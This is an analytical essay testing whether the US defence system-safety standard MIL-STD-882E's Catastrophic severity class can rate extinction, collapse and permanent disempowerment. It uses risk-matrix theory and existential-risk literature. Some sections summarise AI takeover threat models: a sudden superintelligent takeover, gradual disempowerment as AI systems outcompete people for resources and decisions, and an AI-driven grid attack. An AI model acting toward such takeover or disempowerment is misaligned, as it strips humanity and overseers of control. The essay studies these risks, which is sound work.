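# Whether existential outcomes fit a severity scale topped by death or system loss

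## What the Catastrophic category in MIL-STD-882E covers and what it triggers

MIL-STD-882E is the United States Department of Defense's standard for system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for dangers in machines, weapons and software before they hurt anyone and decides how much of the remaining danger is tolerable. The department issued the first version in 1969 and has revised it since. Its engineers and contractors rate each danger by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, and a table converts the two ratings into a level of risk. Catastrophic is the worst severity class, and it includes any possible accident that could kill one person or cost $10 million. The class has no upper limit, so human extinction, if it fits the scale at all, would be in the same class as a single fatal crash. How well it fits depends first on what engineers use the class for.

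### The terms

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the version now in use, is dated 11 May 2012 and replaced a 2000 revision. A modest amendment, Change 1, followed in September 2023. The standard covers hardware, software and infrastructure from design through testing and use to disposal. It applies when a contract cites it. If the contract names no particular tasks, only the sections on definitions and general requirements bind the contractor. The general requirements contain the three tables below.

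In those definitions, a hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to an accident. The department calls the accident a mishap, meaning an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury or occupational illness, damage to or loss of equipment or property, or harm to the environment. In an example from an earlier revision, the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977), fuel in an undesired location is a hazard, but the fuel itself is not. A fire that resulted would be the mishap.

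Only unintentional harm counts as a mishap, so the definition covers a missile exploding on its launcher but not the deaths of people its crew aimed at. The department makes an exception for environmental harm, which counts even when it comes from a planned event.

Severity is the magnitude of a mishap's potential consequences to lives, health, equipment, property, the environment or money. Probability is the likelihood that the mishap will happen. Risk combines the two. An engineer picks one class from each scale and looks up the result, without multiplying the two.

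### The three tables

Table I of the standard sorts severity into four categories. Meeting any one criterion in a row is enough to put a mishap there.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2 Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that could put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
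| 3 Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more working days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4 Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Monetary loss includes the cost of repairing or replacing equipment and facilities, environmental cleanup and liabilities, injury and illness, and any known fines. A mishap that harms nobody can therefore reach the top category on monetary loss alone.

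Table II has six probability levels, each with one description for a single item and another for a fleet. The numerical ranges in the last column come from Appendix A, which the Department of Defense offers as an optional example.

| Level | Over the life of one item | Across a fleet | Example range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Frequent | Likely to occur often | Continuously experienced | 10⁻¹ or more |
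| B Probable | Will occur several times | Will occur frequently | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ |
| C Occasional | Likely to occur sometime | Will occur several times | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² |
| D Remote | Unlikely, but possible | Unlikely, but a reasonable person would expect it | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻³ |
| E Improbable | So unlikely that one may assume it will not happen | Unlikely, but possible | Under 10⁻⁶ |
| F Eliminated | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | None |

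Remote is the widest of the bounded levels, spanning a factor of a thousand, while Probable and Occasional each span a factor of ten. The boundary between Remote and Improbable has firmer standing than the others because the mandatory text also puts Improbable at generally less than one in a million. Eliminated is for hazards that engineers have removed altogether, and training, warnings and protective equipment cannot move a mishap to that level. The department prefers real frequency data to verbal judgement and uses the descriptions where no such data exist.

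A severity number joined to a probability letter makes a risk assessment code, such as 1D for Catastrophic and Remote. According to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade body, the code replaced an older value from 1 to 20 and a "Hazard Risk Index". One advantage of the code is that it shows the severity, which a single number would hide. Table III then gives each code a risk level, shown here with severity down the side and probability across the top.

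| Severity | A Frequent | B Probable | C Occasional | D Remote | E Improbable | F Eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium | Eliminated |
| 2 Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 3 Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium | Eliminated |
| 4 Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Eliminated |

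### One hazard through the tables

This example uses invented figures but follows the steps an engineer would. A fuel line in a military transport aircraft runs close to a hot surface in the engine bay. The hazard is fuel that could drip onto the hot surface, and the mishap is a fire in flight. The severity is Catastrophic because the crew could die, and the price of the aircraft would put it in that category even if everyone escaped. If records from similar aircraft suggest two such fires per 10,000 aircraft lifetimes (2 × 10⁻⁴ per lifetime), the probability is Remote, the risk assessment code is 1D, and the risk level is Serious.

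Engineers then try to reduce the risk, and the department ranks their options by effectiveness. The most effective is to choose a design or material that removes the hazard. The next is to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, followed by engineered features such as an automatic fire suppressor, then warning devices, and finally signs, procedures, training and protective gear. If the engineers reroute the line and the estimated probability falls to 3 × 10⁻⁷, the code becomes 1E and the risk level becomes Medium, the lowest possible for a Catastrophic hazard that has not been eliminated.

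The probability, however, depends on the exposure it is divided by. Appendix A allows the life of one item, flight hours, missile firings, miles driven, systems fielded, or years of service. If each aircraft has a life of 20,000 flight hours and the fleet has 400 aircraft, the original hazard, with the fuel line not yet moved, has three different probabilities depending on the exposure used.

| Exposure | Expected fires | Code | Risk level |
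|---|---|---|---|
| One flight hour | 10⁻⁸ | 1E | Medium |
| One aircraft lifetime | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1D | Serious |
| The whole fleet's lifetime | 8 × 10⁻² | 1B | High |

The verbal descriptions support the middle row, because they refer to the life of an item and because a fleet with about a one in twelve chance of ever having such a fire is hardly one where fires "will occur frequently". The descriptions do not settle every case, but the department requires each program to record the numerical definitions it used, so a reviewer can at least see which exposure a rating is based on.

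### What the category triggers, and who accepts the risk

Some consequences depend on a mishap's severity alone, not its probability. A function or component whose failure could cause a Catastrophic mishap counts as safety-critical. Severity also helps determine how much analysis and testing its software must undergo. Programs should avoid relying only on signs, procedures, training and protective gear to control Catastrophic hazards. The Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) was stricter on this point, barring written warnings as the sole safeguard against hazards in the top two categories unless the managing authority granted a specific waiver.

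The safety-critical label and the advice on safeguards apply to Critical hazards too. Table III gives Catastrophic and Critical mishaps different risk levels at only two probability levels. An Occasional mishap is High risk if Catastrophic and Serious if Critical, and a Remote one is Serious if Catastrophic and Medium if Critical.

The main thing a risk level decides is whose signature the program needs. The 2012 text leaves this to DoDI 5000.02, an instruction on how the department buys its systems, but the department has since moved the rule. It now stands in the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), an instruction on engineering, which DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, a briefing from the Pentagon's own engineering office, still cited as the governing text in October 2024. The acceptance levels are these:

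| Risk level | Who accepts it |
|---|---|
| High | The component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a military department or agency, or the Defense Acquisition Executive above them |
| Serious | An official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs |
| Medium and Low | The program manager |

The move changed nothing of substance. The January 2015 version of DoDI 5000.02, quoted in slides from the NDIA (2015), lists the same officials. Under the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5100.24B* (2007), the Assistant Secretary responsible for research, development and acquisition accepted High risk.

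These officials must accept a risk before the program exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. For High and Serious risks, a user representative must formally concur first. The representative speaks for the command whose people will face the danger and must be equal in rank to the accepting official. Each acceptance covers one configuration of the system under given operating conditions, so, as the NDIA points out, a program may need several for the same hazard if a particular test raises the risk. In a joint program, the lead military department or agency has the authority to accept risks.

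The choice of exposure in the fuel-line example determines who decides whether to accept the risk. It is the program manager if the risk is counted per flight hour, and the head of acquisition for the whole Air Force if it is counted over the fleet's lifetime.

Under the standard's definitions, a risk at any level in the table, including High, is acceptable if the appropriate authority is willing to accept it without further mitigation. A Catastrophic rating moves the decision to a higher authority and makes it harder to make without notice, but that authority can still accept the risk.

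### How the wording of the top category changed

People still use the phrase "death or system loss" as shorthand for the top of the scale, but it comes from older revisions of the standard. The department issued the original on 15 July 1969 and replaced it on 28 June 1977. The 1977 text defines a mishap as an unplanned event that leads to death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to or loss of equipment or property. It does not mention the environment in that definition or in its definitions of safety and severity. By common account, the top category covered death and system loss in that revision and in the next, dated 30 March 1984.

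By 19 January 1993, the Catastrophic category read "Death, system loss, or severe environmental damage", and the Department of Defense had also added environmental damage to the definitions of mishap and safety. If the usual account of the 1984 wording is right, environmental damage entered the top category in 1993.

The 1993 table contains no dollar figures. Under a note to the table, each program had to work out with its contractors what "system loss" and the other terms meant for its system. The Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) introduced dollar figures. The evidence for this is indirect but good. The foreword to the 2012 revision lists "increased dollar values for losses" among the changes, and the February 2000 revision is the only one between the 1993 and 2012 versions. The earlier Catastrophic threshold was probably $1 million, since another US military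 severity table from the same period sets its threshold at losses above that amount. The 2012 revision raised it to $10 million.

By 2012, the top category also no longer included "system loss." A destroyed system now counts as a monetary loss. In 1993, the destruction of a $3 million uncrewed aircraft would have been Catastrophic, provided the program's definition of system loss covered it. Today it is Critical if nobody is hurt and the other costs are small.

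Two less visible changes matter for outcomes far outside ordinary engineering. In 1977 hazard severity meant the worst potential consequence of a hazard, and in 1993 it meant an assessment of "the worst credible mishap" that a hazard could cause. The 2012 definition drops both "worst" and "credible" and refers only to the magnitude of potential consequences, so engineers have less guidance on how remote a chain of events to consider when choosing a category.

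Under the 1993 revision, programs were also to distinguish between hazards with the same rating, where necessary, by weighing each one's effect on mission capability and on social, economic and political factors. The department's example was a small release of radioactive material, which might cause no physical damage but do a program extreme social and political harm. The current steps for assessing risk do not include this comparison.

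Change 1 to MIL-STD-882E, dated 27 September 2023, did not alter the Catastrophic category. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales 2023) lists the revisions, and the severity table is not among them. The change was meant to bring civilian harm into the standard, under a plan that the Secretary of Defense had approved the year before. It added a definition that covers civilian deaths, injuries and destroyed civilian property in military operations. As far as practicable, the definition also covers damage to the essential services and systems on which civilian life depends. Change 1 then named civilian harm mitigation among the kinds of requirement that a program should identify, which could mean, for example, a weapon that its crew can abort after launch. The current standard therefore includes harm to the workings of a society as a source of design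 requirements, but not as a criterion for Catastrophic.

No Revision F has been issued yet. In June 2026 a commercial standards catalogue listed the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is the Change 1 text, as active and most current. A joint working group has been considering a successor since 2021. It first looked for a private standard to adopt, identified 31 candidates, fully evaluated one, and rejected it in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that the group's technical members had since found 62 gaps in the present text. The Air Force would draft a Revision F only if the working group recommends one and the Defense Standardization Council approves.

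### When a program may use different tables

Programs must use the severity and probability definitions and the risk matrix in the standard's three tables unless someone formally approves tailored alternatives under the policy of their "DoD Component", the military department or defence agency they belong to. The alternatives must be "derived from Tables I through III". The Department of Defense's rules for assessing a risk and for accepting one both require this approval, so a program cannot rate a hazard on the standard tables and then seek acceptance on an unapproved scale.

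In the 1993 version of the standard, the printed categories were guidance. Adaptation to each program was "generally required", and a program could use another technique if the managing authority approved. Since 2012 the printed tables have been the default, and any departure must be approved and visibly derived from them.

Organisations do use the clause. The Space and Missile Systems Center, the Air Force's space acquisition arm, issued *Tailoring for MIL-STD-882E Including SMC Safety Requirements* (2019), a revision of a document it had first published six months after the standard. Under the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), staff at the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, an Air Force test centre in Tennessee, rate hazards on their own matrix, whose High level is equivalent to High in Table III. Their commander approves High risks without consulting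 anyone outside, and the centre notifies two higher safety offices within five working days.

The department never defines "derived". Changing a dollar threshold to suit a fleet of cheap drones would surely qualify, and so would splitting the Remote level in two. Adding a fifth severity category above Catastrophic is less clear. One could argue that it only subdivides Table I, since everything in the new category would previously have been Catastrophic, or that five severity categories, and perhaps a new risk level, make it a different matrix. In practice, the component's approving official would have to decide.

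## Whether extinction and permanent disempowerment meet the Catastrophic criteria

The Department of Defense wrote its severity table for events such as a fire in a military aircraft. Philosophers who study threats to humanity use a much larger unit, the existential catastrophe, which is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its future potential. Bostrom (2002) developed the idea in *Existential Risks* by grading risks by scope (how many people they affect) and intensity (how badly they affect them). He called a risk existential if it threatens all of humanity and is "terminal", meaning that its victims either die or suffer irreversible damage that ruins their chance of the life they hope for. A worldwide Nazi-style regime that lasted ten years would not qualify, because humanity could recover from it.

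Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided existential risks into four classes: extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the highest level of technology open to it; flawed realization, in which it reaches that level but in a hopelessly bad form; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches that level in a good form but then loses its prospects. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, uses three classes, based on the kind of world that humanity can no longer escape: one without humans, one without civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization continues in a terrible form.

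Three endpoints cover most existential outcomes. Extinction means that no humans remain. Irrecoverable collapse means that people survive but permanently lose the institutions, technology and organization needed to rebuild a civilization. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to steer its own future, even if people live comfortably. It is narrower than Ord's dystopia, since a world dictatorship run by humans could be a dystopia and still leave some humans in control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual preprint from October, uses nearly the same three endpoints.

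Some writers use "existential risk" for extinction alone. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes this narrower use as more common in the literature. Under this definition, almost every existential risk would meet the Catastrophic criteria, but only because the definition excludes the difficult cases.

### The four criteria

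The table below applies all four Catastrophic criteria to the three endpoints, with disempowerment split by whether people can still meet their basic needs.

| Outcome | Death | Permanent total disability | Irreversible, significant environmental impact | Loss of $10 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes, in every realistic case | Likely | Depends on the cause | Yes |
| Irrecoverable collapse | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | Depends on the cause | Yes |
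| Disempowerment, basic needs unmet | Yes | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Disempowerment amid prosperity | No | Not on the ordinary meaning | Only as a side effect | Only as a side effect |

Extinction meets the Catastrophic criteria because one death is enough, with one odd exception. Ord observed in *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, that humanity could in principle end without harm to anyone alive, if everyone painlessly disappeared at the end of a natural life. He thought almost every realistic scenario would be far worse. A contaminant that made everyone sterile would come close to his exception. It would kill nobody, and sterility does not stop people from working, so the death and disability criteria might not be met. The mishap would still correctly be rated Catastrophic, but for its cost and not because the species would end. The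 Department of Defense counts the cost of injury and illness as monetary loss, and treating billions of patients would cost far more than $10 million.

Irrecoverable collapse also qualifies easily, since a breakdown of food supplies, hospitals and power grids would kill people. But a collapse that the survivors could reverse gets the same rating. Bostrom suggests that one might expect people to rebuild even after a complete collapse, so anyone who predicts a permanent one has to explain why recovery would fail. That explanation doesn't affect the severity rating. The department's table rates permanent disability higher than an injury that heals, and irreversible environmental damage higher than reversible damage, but it makes no such distinction for a society.

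Permanent disempowerment is harder to rate than extinction, even with a single victim. Bostrom's examples of terminal harm to one person are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. The severity table covers death and brain injury. It rates a sprained ankle that causes one lost working day as Marginal, but has no rating for the lifelong captivity of a healthy person.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how something similar could happen to everyone at once. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests largely because they depend on human work and cooperation, and that AI could end this dependence. In the milder version, relative disempowerment, people stay wealthy, perhaps by owning capital or receiving a universal basic income, while labour's share of the economy falls towards zero and AI systems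 make more and more of the decisions. The economy grows quickly, but eventually almost all of its activity might serve AI operations that have no human purpose.

Nobody dies in the disempowerment scenario. The department leaves "permanent total disability" undefined, but the term ordinarily means an injury or illness after which a person can never work again. People in the scenario can never earn a living from work because nobody needs to hire them, so calling them disabled would strain the term. The environmental criterion could apply if the new computing infrastructure permanently destroyed a habitat, even though people had planned the construction, since the department counts environmental harm from planned events. The rating would then be based on the loss of the habitat, not on the disempowerment.

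Even the more promising criterion, monetary loss, could miss disempowerment, because the department's list of costs leaves out wages that stop going to workers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60%, where it has stayed for over a century. Workers could lose that entire share without increasing the total the department counts.

If a side effect did cost $10 million, the rating would lead engineers to the wrong remedy. Suppose a company's software contributes to a loss of human control and also exposes the company to a $12 million fine. Cutting the fine to $8 million would lower the rating from Catastrophic to Critical without changing the loss of control.

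Kulveit and colleagues also describe a harsher version, absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs, even in a rich economy. People would presumably die, so the death criterion would apply. The severity table therefore separates the two versions by whether people starve, although humanity loses control of its future in both.

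The department treats loss of human control as a possible cause of harm, not as a harm in itself. Engineers assign each safety-related software function a control category based on its autonomy and authority, and more autonomy makes a possible death or expensive loss more worrying. The department defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to property or the environment.

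A program would struggle to fix this by tailoring the tables. The tailoring clause covers only the three tables, while the definitions of mishap, severity and safety are in a separate, mandatory part of the 2012 text. A program could split the Catastrophic category by number of deaths without changing those definitions, but a new criterion for loss of human control would add a harm that is not a mishap under them.

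### Harm that somebody intends

The restriction to unintentional harm excludes deliberate killing, whatever the death toll. Bostrom's "bangs" are relatively sudden extinctions caused by either accidents or deliberate acts of destruction. If a virus leaked from a laboratory and killed everyone, the mishap would be Catastrophic. If a terrorist released the same virus intending those deaths, then on a plain reading there would be no mishap to rate. Bostrom judged accidental misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology a smaller concern than malicious misuse, so the definition of a mishap may exclude the more worrying route to extinction.

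A broader reading would include some misuse. The Department of Defense defines a hazard as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event, and the people running a weapons program don't plan for an attack with a stolen weapon to happen. However, the definition of mishap applies "unintentional" to the death itself, without specifying whose intention matters. An engineer could argue that only the intentions of the people who build and operate the system count. The foreword weighs against this argument, because in it the department commits to protecting personnel from accidental death.

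Real events can mix accident and intention. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American patrol boats dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the captain took them for an attack and ordered his crew to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, who happened to be aboard, talked him out of it. Had the captain fired, he would have meant to kill the American crews but not to start the all-out nuclear war that Ord thinks would probably have followed. The governments fighting that war would still have launched their missiles on purpose, so almost every death would have been intentional even if nobody had intended the overall outcome.

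Excluding misuse matters less for a system that could cause the same outcome by accident, since the accident would already be rated Catastrophic. But the probability level would then cover only accidents, so if misuse is more likely, the risk assessment code would understate the danger.

### An outcome that can happen only once

The verbal descriptions of the probability levels refer mostly to how often a mishap will happen, and extinction can happen at most once. Under the descriptions for a single item, an engineer could therefore never rate extinction Frequent (likely to occur often) or Probable (occurring several times). The highest level available is Occasional, for a mishap likely to occur at some time. This limit does not lower the risk rating, because a Catastrophic mishap is High risk at all three levels.

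The fleet descriptions are harder to apply to a one-time event. Occasional there means that the mishap will occur several times, so a one-time event can be rated no higher than Remote, and a Catastrophic mishap at Remote is a Serious risk. Read literally, the fleet descriptions would put even near-certain extinction below the High level, and an official who oversees a group of programs would make the decision.

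Numerical criteria would avoid this problem, but nobody has frequency data on human extinction, so the verbal descriptions would apply. Bostrom instead uses the best current subjective estimate of probability. A reviewer who expects failure rates probably would not accept a philosopher's considered judgement.

If a program did accept such judgements, it could use Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, as reported in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*: one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and about one in 1,000 from nuclear war. The table below places them in the department's example ranges, first per century and then as an average per year.

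| Source of risk | Chance per century | Level and risk | Average chance per year | Level and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 in 10 | Frequent, High | About 1 × 10⁻³ | Occasional, High |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Probable, High | About 3 × 10⁻⁴ | Remote, Serious |
| Nuclear war | About 1 in 1,000 | Occasional, High | About 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Remote, Serious |

These are one philosopher's estimates, and each covers every route to catastrophe from its source, whereas an engineer rates one hazard in one system. Still, the table shows that using numbers avoids the problem with the wording, and that the result then depends on the exposure chosen, as it did for the fuel line. Choosing an exposure is harder here because humanity has no agreed service life.

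The last step of the department's process also doesn't work for a one-time event. Once a system is in service, mishap reports and experience with similar systems may show that a risk is higher than engineers thought, and the responsible official must then accept the revised risk. For example, a fleet that has more fires than expected gets a worse rating. Nobody would be left to report an extinction. People could still report permanent disempowerment, but no human authority could act on the report. Bostrom makes a related point about societies, whose attitudes to fires, epidemics and wars developed through long trial and error.

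### Cases with no single accident

A mishap can be a series of events, so gradual disempowerment is not excluded for being slow, but its steps fit the definition poorly. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm hands decisions to AI because it cannot otherwise compete with rivals that have done so. Companies that profit from the change use their money to influence policy and public opinion. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. People plan most of these steps, and no step need injure anybody. The overall result may be unintentional, but the department does not list that kind of harm.

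An engineer would also have to find the hazard in a particular system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent disempowerment, because the pressure comes from competition among the firms and states that use the systems. Disempowerment could therefore occur even if every system passed its own safety assessment.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a case that fits the severity table somewhat better. She contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with an accumulation of smaller disruptions that wear down society's resilience until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her example, set in 2035, deepfakes have made it nearly impossible to tell real footage from fake, criminals break into networked household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading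 algorithms destabilize markets. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and the blackouts lead to economic crashes, riots and finally larger wars.

An engineer could classify one event in this scenario, and the deaths would make it Catastrophic. But an orchestrated attack triggers it, which again raises the question of intention. The table also gives little warning before that point. Propaganda, surveillance and lost trust meet no criterion at any severity level, and the department does not include investors' losses in a market crash when it adds up costs.

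Treating the disruptions as one series would help in principle. If ten linked breaches each cost $2 million in repairs, each is Critical, but the series costs $20 million and is Catastrophic. However, somebody would have to recognize the series before it was complete, across systems that belong to different organizations.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On that view, gradual disempowerment counts as a catastrophe only if it has a decisive moment, and the best candidate is the point when recovery becomes impossible. That point could pass without any visible event, so an engineer might have nothing to enter in a hazard log.

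Both accounts are hypothetical, and critics question how they are supposed to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two, observes that gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while firms and states still needed people, humans might keep enough influence to reverse the process, and a reversible loss of influence is not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's or Ord's definition. The scenarios can still serve as test cases for a severity table, because a test case only has to be coherent and the objection concerns how likely they are.

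### Whether the endpoints lie on one line

Sienicki and Sienicki argue against ranking existential outcomes by amount of damage, so on their view the scale can't be rescued by treating disempowerment as milder than extinction. They treat existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describe possible futures along three separate dimensions: biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency. Permanent disempowerment of a large, healthy population would be an existential catastrophe with no deaths, while a disaster that killed an extraordinary number of people would not be one if the survivors could recover.

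They also split the probability of an existential outcome in a way that makes the gap in an accident-based scale easy to see. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe and E any of the three endpoints. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The term P(E without C) includes gradual disempowerment with no disaster along the way, and dropping it means assuming that its probability is zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe and that one catastrophe in ten ends in an existential outcome, so P(E and C) is 0.2%. If the chance of reaching an existential outcome gradually is 0.5%, the total existential risk is 0.7%. A register of possible accidents would cover at most 0.2%, less than a third of the total.

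The preprint contains no data or probability estimates and states that it is not a standard engineering failure analysis. Its measure of agency, which runs from 0 to 1, is uncalibrated, and it leaves open how to count influence that a few people hold and most do not. The argument rests on definitions and the pair of contrasting cases. It shows that a death count cannot rank the endpoints, but it does not rule out another common scale. Bostrom, for example, puts all existential risks in the same corner of his grid, where the harm is crushing and affects nearly all future generations, and considers his four classes comparably serious.

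Extinction may not even belong at the top of the scale. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that some moral views count a peaceful extinction as good and a permanent dystopia as very bad. The reviewer suspects that ethical theories agree more widely on avoiding dystopia than on avoiding existential catastrophe in general.

### The reply that the standard was written for defence systems

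A system safety engineer could fairly object that this criticism faults the standard for not doing something it wasn't written to do. The Department of Defense wrote it for defence systems, and it defines a "system" as an organization of hardware, software, people, data and services that performs a designated function. A national economy or a culture does not fit that definition. The department never claimed that its four severity categories cover every way the future could go wrong. The objection therefore succeeds for gradual disempowerment, and the mismatch is not a defect in the standard.

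The reply is weaker for extinction. Programs must consider effects on the public as well as military personnel, and the standard includes an optional task for analysing hazards that arise when several systems operate together. The United States also has nuclear weapons. Bostrom warns that large arsenals on hair-trigger alert carry a significant risk of accidental war. He argues that nobody can be sure humanity would survive an all-out nuclear exchange, although Ord guesses that it would. An unintended launch is a mishap in the ordinary sense of the word. Whatever other safety rules apply to nuclear weapons, the severity table would put that launch in the same category as the death of one mechanic.

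People outside defence who use the four categories to rate AI systems cannot give the reply, because they have chosen to apply the scale beyond its purpose. The list of harms they adopt has no entry for the loss of human control, so they would have to add one.

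## What information is lost when the top category has no upper limit

The Department of Defense's scale puts extinction in the same category as one mechanic's death. This is an extreme case of range compression, in which risks of very different size receive the same rating. All risk matrices compress risks this way, and Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, describes their purpose as turning a continuum of risk into a few bands. Wider bands lose more information. Most of the department's bands have an upper and a lower limit, but the Catastrophic category has no upper limit and the Improbable level has no lower limit above zero.

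### Ordered levels and arithmetic

The severity categories form an ordinal scale, so the levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. Death is worse than a permanent partial disability, which is worse than a lost working day, but the numbers 1, 2 and 3 don't measure how much worse. Only the dollar criteria have distances, with boundaries that rise tenfold at each step up in severity.

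When people multiply ordinal numbers, the result depends on how they numbered the levels. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a magazine summary of work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes this problem in the oil and gas industry. Of 30 papers the three reviewed, 25 gave worse outcomes higher scores and five gave them lower scores. On the department's scale, the same choice would reverse the order of a Catastrophic and Improbable mishap (1E) and a Critical and Remote one (2D) if each were scored by multiplying its severity number by its probability number.

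| Numbering | Score of 1E | Score of 2D | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher number is worse | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2D |
| Lower number is worse | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1E |

The department avoids this problem because its engineers look up the risk level instead of calculating it. Some defence manuals, however, require staff to multiply probability by severity, according to *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (Gregorian and Yoo, 2021), a master's thesis that two serving officers wrote at MIT.

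### Cox's conditions and the department's matrix

Looking up a risk level in a matrix instead of multiplying severity by probability does not prevent range compression. Cox (2008) studied the problem mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and named an earlier revision of MIL-STD-882 among the standards that had encouraged organisations to adopt matrices. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk. When more severe hazards are also less likely, it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. An accident that could cause extinction but has a tiny estimated probability is an extreme case of this pattern.

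Cox then looked for the conditions under which a matrix would at least be coherent. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three he chose, taking the size of a risk to be its probability multiplied by its impact:

- Weak consistency: every risk in the highest level is larger than every risk in the lowest level.
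- Betweenness: a gradual rise in both probability and severity never jumps from the lowest level to the highest without passing through an intermediate one.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size get equal ratings. No matrix can achieve this fully, so Cox required it only for the highest and lowest levels.

If severity runs across a grid and probability runs up it, risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes down to the right. The edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve always cuts through cells. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, and that a lowest-level cell and a highest-level cell share a vertical edge at severity 0.5, between probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. A risk with severity 0.49 and probability 0.59 falls in the lowest-level cell, and its size is about 0.29. A risk with severity 0.51 and probability 0.41 falls in the highest-level cell, but its size is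 only about 0.21. The larger risk gets the lower rating, so weak consistency rules out any shared edge between the two levels.

Cox proved from the three conditions that every cell in the lowest-probability row or the lowest-severity column must have the lowest rating, and that no cell in the next row or column can have the highest. With three colours, only one arrangement of ratings on a three-by-three or four-by-four grid meets the conditions.

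The department's matrix meets most of this test's conditions. Under the standard's dollar thresholds and example probability ranges, the smallest expected loss rated High is $10,000 (a $10 million loss with a one-in-a-thousand chance), and the largest rated Low is just under $1,000. The matrix therefore satisfies weak consistency with a tenfold margin. It also satisfies betweenness, since Low appears only in the Negligible column, High only in the Catastrophic and Critical columns, and the Marginal column lies between them.

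Cox's theorem would make the whole Improbable row Low, but the department rates Improbable mishaps Medium in every category except Negligible. An Improbable mishap in the Marginal category has an expected loss of less than $1, so the department is stricter there than expected loss requires.

Cell 1E differs because the Catastrophic category has no maximum, unlike Cox's scales. Under consistent colouring, a cell may have an intermediate rating if it contains some risks larger than some in the highest level and others smaller than some in the lowest. Cell 1E contains both. A $10 million loss at one chance in a billion has an expected value of one cent, while a hazard that threatens everyone alive can exceed many hazards rated High. Cox's rule would rate such a cell Medium, but an official can learn almost nothing from that rating about the size of the risk.

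### One death and 8 billion deaths

The hazards in the table below are invented. Expected deaths are the number of people a mishap would kill multiplied by its probability.

| Hazard | Deaths | Probability | Code | Risk level | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare single death | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1E | Medium | 0.0000001 |
| Rare extinction | 8 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1E | Medium | 800 |
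| Rare disaster | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1D | Serious | 0.01 |
| Likelier single death | 1 | 1 in 200 | 1C | High | 0.005 |

The rare single death and the rare extinction have the same rating, although their expected deaths differ by a factor of 8 billion. The likelier single death has a higher rating than the extinction but 1/160,000 as many expected deaths. The three hazards with different ratings are ranked in reverse order of expected deaths, which is the worse-than-random case that Cox described.

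These comparisons treat expected deaths as a measure of risk, which not everyone accepts. Glen Alleman, who described using risk matrices in a crewed spaceflight program, objected in a comment on the Eight to Late post that probability and impact are both distributions, so nobody can simply multiply them. The blogger accepted the point but replied that Cox's results still apply to anyone who defines risk by a formula such as probability times impact. Averaging is especially artificial for extinction, because either nobody or everybody would die, never 800 people.

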